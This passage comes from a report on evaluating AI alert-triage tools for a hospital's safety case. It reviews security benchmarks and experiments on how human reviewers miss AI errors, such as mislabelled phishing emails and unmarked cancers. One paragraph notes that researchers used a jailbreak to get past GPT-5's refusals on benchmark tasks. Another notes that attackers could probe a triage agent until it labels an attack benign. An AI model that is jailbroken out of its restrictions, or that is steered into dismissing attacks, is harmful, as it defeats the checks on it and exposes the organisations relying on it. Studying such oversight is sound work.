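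Tsegai and colleagues, whose finding about empty searches came up earlier, built a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH that tests the triage decision itself. Its raw material is a public set of logs from the Austrian Institute of Technology. Researchers there set up eight simulated company networks, attacked each one in several stages, and marked the log entries that the attack produced. ALERT-BENCH turns these logs into a test in four steps:

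1. Software replays the logs in time order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and keeps the original timestamps.
2. Wazuh's detection rules fire on the replayed records and raise alerts. The logs also contain alerts from Suricata, a network monitor.
3. A matching procedure compares each alert with the marked entries. Alerts that match count as attacks, and all others count as benign.
4. The tool receives one alert, without its label, and has to escalate or dismiss it. It can search the SIEM by rule, machine, user, address or time before it decides.

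The fourth step resembles an analyst's job because the tool has to work out what to look for. In the third, a real attack alert would count as benign if the researchers failed to mark an entry. A few alerts may be impossible to judge from their text. Three attack alerts in the sample came from log lines identical to benign ones except for the time and process number.

For the main test, Tsegai and colleagues chose the network with the fewest alerts, which made it practical to run several agents on the same material. They drew 1,247 alerts from its four days of logs, 225 of them attack-related.

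### Five agents on the same alerts

They then compared five common ways of organising an agent. All five used the same search tools and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Direct-Prompt runs up to three searches and gives a verdict. ReAct runs up to five and uses each result to choose the next. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine criticises its own verdict and may revise it, and Chain-of-Verification does the same after writing and answering checking questions.

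Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

The five agents used the same model and differed only in how they worked, yet they often missed different attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attacks got past all five, so a centre that escalated an alert whenever any agent did would have missed 11.6% of the attacks. It would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 benign alerts.

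Three patterns in the investigation records help to explain the misses. The first is that agents treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. This habit could go unnoticed in casual testing because, across the five agents, 937 of the 1,148 dismissals made after finding no records were correct. The other 211 were missed attacks, about a third of all the misses.

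Self-review also did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 16 wrong verdicts to right ones and 79 right verdicts to wrong ones, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and spoiled 132. Self-Refine's new errors were mostly escalations of benign alerts, while Chain-of-Verification's were mostly failures to escalate attacks. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had found no new record and was only rereading what it already had.

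Finally, the agents investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. Closing should need better evidence, since a wrong closure is harder to discover. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before each closure and 1.24 before each escalation.

### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed their own system, AIDA, around these failures. It divides the work among four components:

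- The Strategist decides what to search for and commits itself to a proposed verdict, citing the evidence.
- The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches. It records an empty result differently from a failed search.
- The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge weighs both sides and decides, or asks for another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, it needs either positive evidence of a benign cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it.

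In one case, the alert was for a successful email login. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed escalating the alert because this seemed too fast for a person. The Adversary replied that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which 12 were benign. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

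The Adversary and the Judge reduced AIDA's false alarms but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to dismiss a benign alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation, so the Strategist had already flagged all 218 of the attacks that AIDA caught. In a smaller trial on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system, and adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one.

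So the low miss rate seems to come from how the Strategist works, and probably in large part from its instructions. These state that dismissal is the riskier decision, that finding nothing doesn't make an alert benign, and that for scans, the alert text may be the only sign of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the instructions may suit this campaign better than others. A hospital therefore needs separate evidence for a vendor's account of why a tool works, such as trials that remove each part in turn.

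### One campaign and two rules

The 3.1% also depends on what was in the sample.

| Stage of the attack | Attack alerts | Missed by AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Directory enumeration (guessing the addresses of web pages) | 126 | 2 |
| Scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses | 94 | 1 |
| Scanning for network services | 3 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 2 | 1 |

Two web-server rules, both triggered by bad page requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on benign activity in this sample. A one-line script that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed all others would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, outperforming AIDA on both measures.

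That script is unsuitable for real use, because a public website gets plenty of bad requests from broken links and harmless software. It also relies on knowing the answers in advance, and AIDA didn't have them. But if a script can win without investigating anything, the sample contains very few of the cases a hospital would buy an agent for, where an attack and a benign event look alike and only further searching can tell them apart.

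AIDA missed four of the five alerts from the last two stages. Five alerts are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but privilege escalation is much closer to real damage than a web scan, and the overall miss rate hardly reflects how AIDA performed on these stages. The 225 alerts also aren't independent tests. They all come from one intrusion, so the cautious count from the last section treats them as one test. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate would be about 1.5% to 6.3%.

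Attacks made up 18% of the sample, which also inflates AIDA's precision. About 95% of the alerts it escalated were attacks, but at one attack per thousand alerts and the same error rates, that figure would be below 8%. With 600 alerts a day, the hospital would get a manageable queue of about seven false alarms a day and a real attack roughly every other day.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second network from the same collection, with the same instructions. The attack there included stolen data and cracked passwords, and AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms. This makes it less likely that the instructions fit only one campaign, but 20 alerts spread over six kinds of attack activity would average about three each. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing but the original alert. It dismissed the alert,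 and the other two agents agreed. The Adversary and the Judge don't search, so they also lack any evidence the Strategist misses unless they ask for another round, which they never did with GPT-4.1.

The result also depends on the model. On the 300-alert sample, AIDA caught 50 of 54 attacks with both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. It caught 33 with GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times larger than Qwen3.5 9B, and 5 with Llama 3.1 8B. The old score is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will perform after a vendor changes the model.

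Records from working security centres have more realistic alerts than staged tests, without the artificial mix of attacks, but their labels are less reliable. Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from production centres. On alerts that needed action, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The test treated the outcomes analysts had recorded as correct, so a tool that made the same mistakes as the analysts would have been credited for them. A safety case would benefit from both kinds of test.

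### Easier and harder tests

Some benchmarks give the tool more help than ALERT-BENCH does and others give less, so scores vary widely. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which includes 135 alerts. Each comes with a recording of the relevant network traffic, and the model has to decide whether the alert is a true or a false positive. It can analyse the recording with security software, but someone has already chosen the evidence. GPT-5 was right on 98% of the alerts from one source and 97.1% of those from another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 96% and 88.6%.

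Only 55 of the 135 alerts were attacks, and GPT-5 caught 52 of them. A tool that missed 10% of attacks, the hospital's limit in G2, would catch at least 52 of 55 about one time in five. The score is also hard to apply to a product. GPT-5 refused some of the benchmark's tasks as policy violations, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions. A hospital's tool would presumably run without one and might refuse to analyse the most important alerts.

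SIABench also has 25 complete incidents, each with a series of questions about what the attacker did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of about 82% of the questions per incident but got every question right in only 8 incidents, and no other model did better. It correctly answered all the questions about reconnaissance, the early scanning stage, but 74% of those about how attackers hid their activity. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) reports a similar gap between reconnaissance and rarer tactics for a model trained to name attackers' tactics from logs. ALERT-BENCH's main sample is mostly scans, so its average is probably optimistic.

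*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to searching. The researchers simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. For each question, the agent gets a description of one alert and must find a fact further along the trail of evidence, such as an account's identifier. It earns full marks for the right answer and partial marks for useful facts found along the way. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.606 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Every question assumes that an attack took place, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms or whether the agent would have escalated the alert.

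*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models' background skills with multiple-choice questions about malware and about published reports on attackers. To get a question right, a model had to select every correct option and no wrong one. Models got 23–34% of the malware questions right and 43–53% of the questions about reports, where guessing would give under 2%. The malware scores were originally lower, at 15–28% according to Cyber Security News, but a group at Microsoft found a bug in the benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results. An assessor who relies on a benchmark should ask who has checked its scoring software.

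*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether agents can find the exact time of every malicious event in 75,000 to 135,000 raw log records, with no alert to start from. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 3.8%. This is threat hunting, not triage, but it gives an idea of how much of the work a detector does before a triage tool starts.

| Benchmark | What the tool starts with | What it must produce | Best result |
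|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues, SIABench alerts | An alert and the relevant traffic | True or false positive | 98% and 97.1% correct |
| Tsegai and colleagues, ALERT-BENCH | An alert and searchable logs | Escalate or dismiss | 96.9% of attacks caught, 1.2% of benign alerts escalated |
| Wu and colleagues, ExCyTIn-Bench | An alert from a known attack and searchable logs | One fact about the attack | 0.606 out of 1 |
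| Deason and colleagues, CyberSOCEval | A malware or threat report | Multiple-choice answers | 34% and 53% correct |
| Chona and colleagues, Cyber Defense Benchmark | Raw logs only | The time of every malicious event | 3.8% found |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and scoring differ. *DiagChain* (2026) concludes from recent investigation benchmarks that success depends on how long the trail is, how much data the agent must search, how it receives the context and how many steps it may take. Companies have released stronger models since most of these tests, so current tools may well do better. A vendor's claim of "98% on a security benchmark" is of little use to the hospital unless it knows which row the figure belongs to.

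### Using the results in a safety case

Recorded tests are most useful for finding reasons to doubt a tool. If a tool dismisses 40% of simple web scans on another organization's network, the hospital has good grounds to doubt G2, the claim that the tool misses at most 10% on the hospital's own network. A good score is weaker evidence for G2, because the hospital's own alerts may be harder.

Recordings are also well suited to comparing versions. Under G5, the hospital has to show that its claims still hold after each update. Its engineers can run the old and new versions on the same alerts and look at every verdict that changed. This works even if the recordings are unrepresentative, as long as nobody reads the score as a miss rate for the live network. If the new version dismisses attacks that the old one caught, that needs an explanation before the new version goes live.

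Engineers can test the other half of G2, on failed log searches, by deleting a log source from the replay. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the logs systematically in *APTInvestBench*, with 370 cases under seven conditions, because an agent's success with one set of logs doesn't show that it can cope with another. Across eleven models, agents found enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could have revealed.

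That is one reason why a public benchmark can't show how a tool will perform on the local network. The hospital has its own detection rules, gaps in its logs and unusual but harmless routines, such as a scanner that sends images to an archive every night. Deason and colleagues say that their scores don't predict performance in a particular organisation, and they expect organisations to build their own test sets. The hospital could hire testers to attack a copy of its network, mark what they did, and replay the logs through its own rules. The result would bear on G2 far more directly than any published score, though the testers would still have to choose which attacks to stage.

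Tests on recorded attacks can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A language model may also have been trained on public recordings or on articles explaining them. Jajodia and colleagues took their incidents from training websites with published solutions, so they reworded the questions and renamed the files. They also tested GPT-5 on 20 questions published after its training data ended. It got 17 right, which suggests that it wasn't relying mainly on memory. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might study agents' behaviour on public benchmarks to find weaknesses. An attacker could also keep trying variations of an attack until the tool labels one benign.

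None of these tests includes a reviewer, so none can support G3 or G4. Tsegai and colleagues leave for future work how analysts would use AIDA's record of its investigation and when they would override AIDA. A readable record may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' test, agents found evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions, but the log entries cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. A reviewer who read only the report would therefore have less evidence than the agent did.

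Recorded tests can still be used to test reviewers, because they produce the list of the tool's own errors that G4 needs. AIDA's seven misses would be too few, and no reviewer could recognise three of them from the text alone, because their log lines were identical to benign ones. To collect 50 usable errors from a tool this accurate, a hospital would have to replay well over 1,600 attack alerts from many different intrusions.

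## Controlled experiments with human reviewers

To support G3 and G4, the hospital has to measure how often reviewers correct the tool's mistakes, which requires showing them cases with incorrect verdicts from the tool. The most informative experiments also give the same cases to a second group without the tool's output, to distinguish errors caused by hard cases from errors caused by misleading verdicts.

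### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. When employees report suspicious emails, the security team has to pick out the real attacks from the harmless newsletters. Microsoft sells an agent for this job, and Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each analyst sorted 25 emails into malicious and not malicious, using screenshots, the raw text, a list of links and cleaned attachments. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

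- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email. The emails that the agent had flagged came first.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group, but without the verdicts, and didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. This left no errors for the analysts to catch, so Bono planted some, labeling ten malicious emails "not malicious" and five harmless ones "malicious". Each false "not malicious" verdict came with a justification suited to a harmless email of the same type. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the justification for a genuine one.

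Every analyst's queue contained two planted errors, one missed attack and one false alarm, plus four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. The agent therefore appeared to catch four of five attacks (80% recall), and four of its five flags were correct (80% precision). According to Bono, both rates are close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

The aware group read in the instructions that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay ranged from $35 for a good-faith attempt to $85 for the top tenth, depending on speed and accuracy. Participants earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email.

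### How analysts treated wrong verdicts

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The control group saw no verdicts, so its column shows how often unaided analysts made the same decision about the same kinds of email. In the last row, which matters most for missed attacks, about 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed the attack that the agent had labelled harmless, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group.

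The control group missed 17% of the attacks with planted verdicts and 18% of the others, so the two sets were about equally hard. The large gap between reviewers' results after right and wrong verdicts therefore can't have arisen just because the tool fails on hard cases, as it could in the probability models. The agent's output must have caused most of the gap, though the order of the queue may have contributed, because the aware group always saw the mislabelled attack among 19 harmless emails. The blind group's results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report them for this comparison.

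The verdicts also reduced false alarms. Aware analysts wrongly called 14% of the harmless emails malicious when the agent had cleared them, compared with 35% in the control group. Applying the earlier formula to these averages gives a *d′* of about 1.2 with the verdict and 1.3 without it, so the two groups were almost equally good at telling attacks from harmless mail. They differed mainly in their threshold for calling an email malicious. The aware analysts' higher threshold was partly sensible, since they knew that 95% of such verdicts were correct, but a reviewer who reasons this way is a weak check on the other 5%.

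For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the difference between 54% and 48% wasn't statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts were not simply accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and notes that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. This conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 points in the opposite direction to 25 points in the observed direction. Both groups failed to catch about half of these false alarms.

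### Whether anyone should read the "benign" pile

Microsoft's agent normally works by automatic closure, so analysts see only the emails it flags. Bono estimated the effect of this arrangement by combining the aware group's decisions on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. The headline result is that analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. The multiple depends heavily on two assumptions:

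| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision | Attacks found per minute, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

About four fifths of the gain comes from not reading the emails that the agent cleared. This follows largely from the makeup of the queue, because a queue containing only attacks has 8.5 times as many attacks per email as one where 11.8% are malicious. The measure also excludes attacks the agent missed. It is calculated from the agent's precision, the analysts' accuracy on flagged attacks and their review time, so an agent that wrongly closed half of all attacks could score just as well.

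Recall has to come from a separate calculation, and the sequential model supplies it. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, then:

recall with automatic closure = 0.80 × 0.88 = 70%

If analysts also read the emails labelled harmless, they catch 54% of the attacks among them:

recall with everything reviewed = (0.80 × 0.88) + (0.20 × 0.54) = 81%

The control group's recall was 79%, though its results for the separate kinds of email imply about 82%. Reviewing everything therefore did about as well as having no agent, and automatic closure probably did worse. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that automatic closure lowered recall by four points, which was not statistically significant. He infers that the productivity gains came with no loss of protection. That inference is too strong, since a trial of this size could easily miss a real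 loss of several points.

Bono also concludes that having analysts read the emails that the agent cleared adds little. Most of these emails are harmless, reading them takes time and attention away from likely attacks, and analysts tend to agree with the agent. The gain from this extra review is 54% of the agent's miss rate, so it depends on the agent's recall. The gain is half a percentage point at 99% recall and under three points at 95%. At 80%, the recall that Bono treats as realistic, it is 11 points, and the extra review prevents more than a third of all missed attacks.

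However, the extra review adds a lot of work. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% recall and precision. It flags 120 emails and clears 880, including 24 attacks. Analysts who read all 880 and behave like the aware group will find 13 of those attacks and wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. They will read about 68 emails and raise about nine false alarms for each attack they find.

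This extra review loses points under the trial's scoring, which counts one attack as equal to four harmless emails. An organisation that weighs errors this way should accept Bono's recommendation. But a hospital where one stolen password could shut down the ward computers may consider a missed attack as bad as hundreds of false alarms, in which case the same data support doing the extra review.

Neither arrangement comes close to meeting the limits in the hospital's safety case. G3 requires reviewers to correct 80% of wrong "benign" verdicts, and these analysts corrected 54%. If the hospital's tool missed 10% of attacks and its reviewers performed like the aware group, the joint miss rate would be 15.4%. Attacks that the tool correctly flagged but reviewers dismissed would account for 10.8 percentage points of this.

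The figures have several limitations. Microsoft tested its own product, in one short session, before the agent was generally available. A fifth of the emails were malicious, a far higher share than among most security alerts, and people search differently when targets are rare. Participants knew the agent's accuracy, which reviewers at work often don't. Each participant saw only one mislabelled attack, so the true figure behind the 46% could be anywhere from about 33% to 60%. The planted verdicts were also on ordinary attacks, which may be easier to catch than those a tool really misses.

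### An earlier result from breast screening

Researchers had seen a similar effect two decades earlier. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study of a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. An earlier trial with 50 readers and 180 cases had found that the tool made no significant difference on average. But the tool had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

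Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and made sure that the tool had failed on 20 of the cancers. It had marked nothing on nine of these and only the wrong places on 11. Twenty readers saw the cases with the tool's marks and recommended further tests for 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were difficult even without the tool, Alberdi and colleagues gave them to 19 other readers without the marks. These readers caught 68% of the cancers.

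| Experiment | The tool's error | Missed with the tool | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Attack labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Cancer with no marks | 79% | 54% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Cancer with marks only in the wrong places | 47% | 34% |

The mammography readers weren't assigned at random, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. With help from six experienced readers, Alberdi and colleagues also identified six cancers that were probably undetectable and repeated the analysis without them. Readers with the tool still missed 67% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for readers without it.

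A lack of marks could mislead readers because the tool usually marked about two places per case, which made an unmarked X-ray quite good evidence that nothing was wrong. Alberdi and colleagues couldn't tell whether readers searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly or noticed something odd and then decided it was harmless. A triage tool that flags anything doubtful might have the same effect, since its rare "benign" verdicts would seem especially trustworthy.

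Readers didn't reliably notice that the tool had become worse. Ten of them answered a questionnaire comparing the new cases with those in the earlier trial. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely on reviewers' impressions to detect a harmful software update, one of the risks G5 has to cover.

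Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but does not eliminate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A hospital that tests only its senior security analysts would probably overestimate how often a less experienced night shift catches the AI's mistakes.

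### Feeling careful and finding the fault

Reviewers who miss an error may believe that they checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 programmers who supervised an AI coding agent. They distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault.

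Each programmer did six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a "silent" fault that passed the check in two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. The silent faults correspond to a wrong "benign" verdict, since nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so an assessor would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

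Most of the programmers who missed a fault had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more faults without all these stages. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, nor did a sensible test with cancelled charges. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund revealed it immediately, because the total should have been zero.

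The equivalent for a security reviewer is a search whose result would differ if the verdict were wrong. Repeating the tool's own searches is more like rerunning the supplied example. Both would appear in an activity log as checking, and the logs in this experiment were of limited use for telling good checks from poor ones. Programmers who fixed a silent fault took longer (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8), but they also spent a greater share of that time not typing. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

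Feedback may help. After three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate on silent faults rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice or differences between tasks could explain some of the improvement. An obvious failure also seemed to make programmers briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is a hint at most.

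The experiment used short exercises and planted faults, and success rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The overall rate of 39% therefore can't be used to estimate any analyst's catch rate. The finding that confidence was not linked to success is more likely to apply elsewhere.

People may also see an error and leave it in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% of cases where the AI rating was correct. An experiment that asks analysts whether they agree with a verdict may therefore overstate how many verdicts they would change.

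### When the error appears to come from an AI

None of these experiments shows whether people defer to AI in particular or to any confident suggestion. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these two explanations in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, which made the mark too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, which made it too lenient.

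The task was easy, because a list next to the work showed which of the five answers were correct, but teachers' final marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair mark on average. Accepting the suggestion unchanged would have left them 3 points away. When the suggestion was too harsh, their marks were about 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair mark if it was labelled as AI, but the label made no significant difference when the suggestion was too lenient.

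Teachers corrected one kind of error somewhat less when the suggested mark was labelled as coming from an AI, but they also left much of the error in place when they thought the mark was a colleague's. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap the suggestion caused. The result gives the hospital reason to doubt that having a second analyst check a first analyst's work would avoid the same problem.

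Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference to how able and responsible the AI seemed to teachers who saw a harsh mark. This explanation is weak because teachers gave these ratings after choosing their mark, and in both situations they rated human graders as more able than the AI. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Differences between these groups were uncertain, but they do not support the idea that people comfortable with technology make better overseers.

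The direction of the error also mattered in the phishing trial, but in a different way. The analysts' decisions shifted significantly only when the agent wrongly called an email harmless, even though a "malicious" verdict might seem the closest equivalent to a harsh mark. A hospital can't use results from teachers to predict which of the tool's errors its own reviewers will accept, so it has to measure how they respond to errors in both directions.

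### Judging before seeing the verdict

An obvious remedy is to hide the verdict until the reviewer has made a decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this. Volunteers read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from a fictitious AI. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, the AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Across the two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly for people who saw it before giving their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues cite a similar result by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people choosing healthier meals deferred less to wrong advice when they judged first, but still sometimes deferred to it.

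Committing to an answer first gives people something to weigh against the tool's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. A confident reviewer is therefore less likely to accept a bad verdict from the tool, but also harder to correct when mistaken.

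Letting people choose when to see advice seems to work less well. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time gave its answer either immediately or only when the participant requested it. When they had to request it, participants did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Overall accuracy was much the same either way, because participants who went without the advice avoided its wrong answers but also missed its correct ones.

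The mammography study suggests that an instruction alone isn't enough. Its readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's marks, but they didn't have to record a decision first. A hospital would therefore have to build the sequence into the software, so that the tool's verdict appears only after the reviewer has entered their own.

The phishing trial gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. If judging first restored the control group's 83% catch rate on mislabelled attacks, and nothing else changed, recall with an 80% agent would rise from 81% to 87%. But the control group also called 35% of harmless emails malicious, so false alarms might return to that rate too. Reviewers would also have to investigate every alert from scratch, losing most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The hospital might use this procedure only for alerts from clinical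 systems. None of these timing experiments used security analysts, so the 87% is only a target to test.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

Vendors more often offer explanations, hoping that reviewers who see the tool's reasons will spot bad ones. In the phishing trial, every verdict came with a justification, and the analysts still missed 46% of the mislabelled attacks. The justifications for the wrong verdicts were designed to be plausible. A real tool's explanation of a wrong verdict is likely to be plausible too, because the tool generates it to support the verdict.

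*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for security alerts. The 24 participants, 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, each used every style on four alerts. A confidence bar showed the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. A written rationale gave the reasons for the answer in two or three sentences. A counterfactual described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar, with the written rationale available on request.

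| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Participants were significantly more accurate with counterfactual and hybrid explanations than with the other two styles. Written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. These results help in choosing between designs, but they don't show that explanations help reviewers catch errors. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, had no group without explanations and didn't report accuracy separately for wrong recommendations, so a style could have scored well simply by persuading people to accept correct advice.

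Other experiments give reason to suspect this. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. For reports that people tended to misread without AI support and that the AI got right, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 89%. The danger arises when the AI is wrong, and *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* summarises evidence that richer explanations can increase trust even when the explanations are incorrect. Kokje and colleagues report that explanations helped in some studies, had no effect in others and increased acceptance of wrong advice in a few.

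*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an AI agent's work. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

Showing a score next to the verdict has not worked well so far. Kokje and colleagues review three earlier face-matching studies that used similarity scores, and the scores didn't stop people from accepting wrong advice in any of them. General warnings may do slightly better. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who received information about errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who didn't. But people who know that a tool makes errors can still miss a particular one, as the phishing analysts did when they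 had exact error rates and missed nearly half of the mislabelled attacks.

The most dramatic figures about displayed confidence come from a simulation with no human participants. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) modeled analysts as fixed rules applied to a public set of network records. With one of the paper's two detection models, a simulated analyst who escalated alerts scoring at least 0.5 missed 23,693 attacks. The simulation assumed that an analyst shown uncorrected confidence scores would wait for a score of 0.7, and this analyst missed 32,490. The recommended display reduced misses to 2,286 but produced about 7,400 more false alarms than the 0.5 rule.

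That display uses corrected probabilities and a threshold based on the cost of each error:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The formula is a sound way to set a tool's escalation rule. But the simulation assumes that analysts will follow the recommended threshold and that uncorrected scores would make them stricter. An experiment would need to test both assumptions. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed such an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but have not yet run it.

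### Evidence without a verdict

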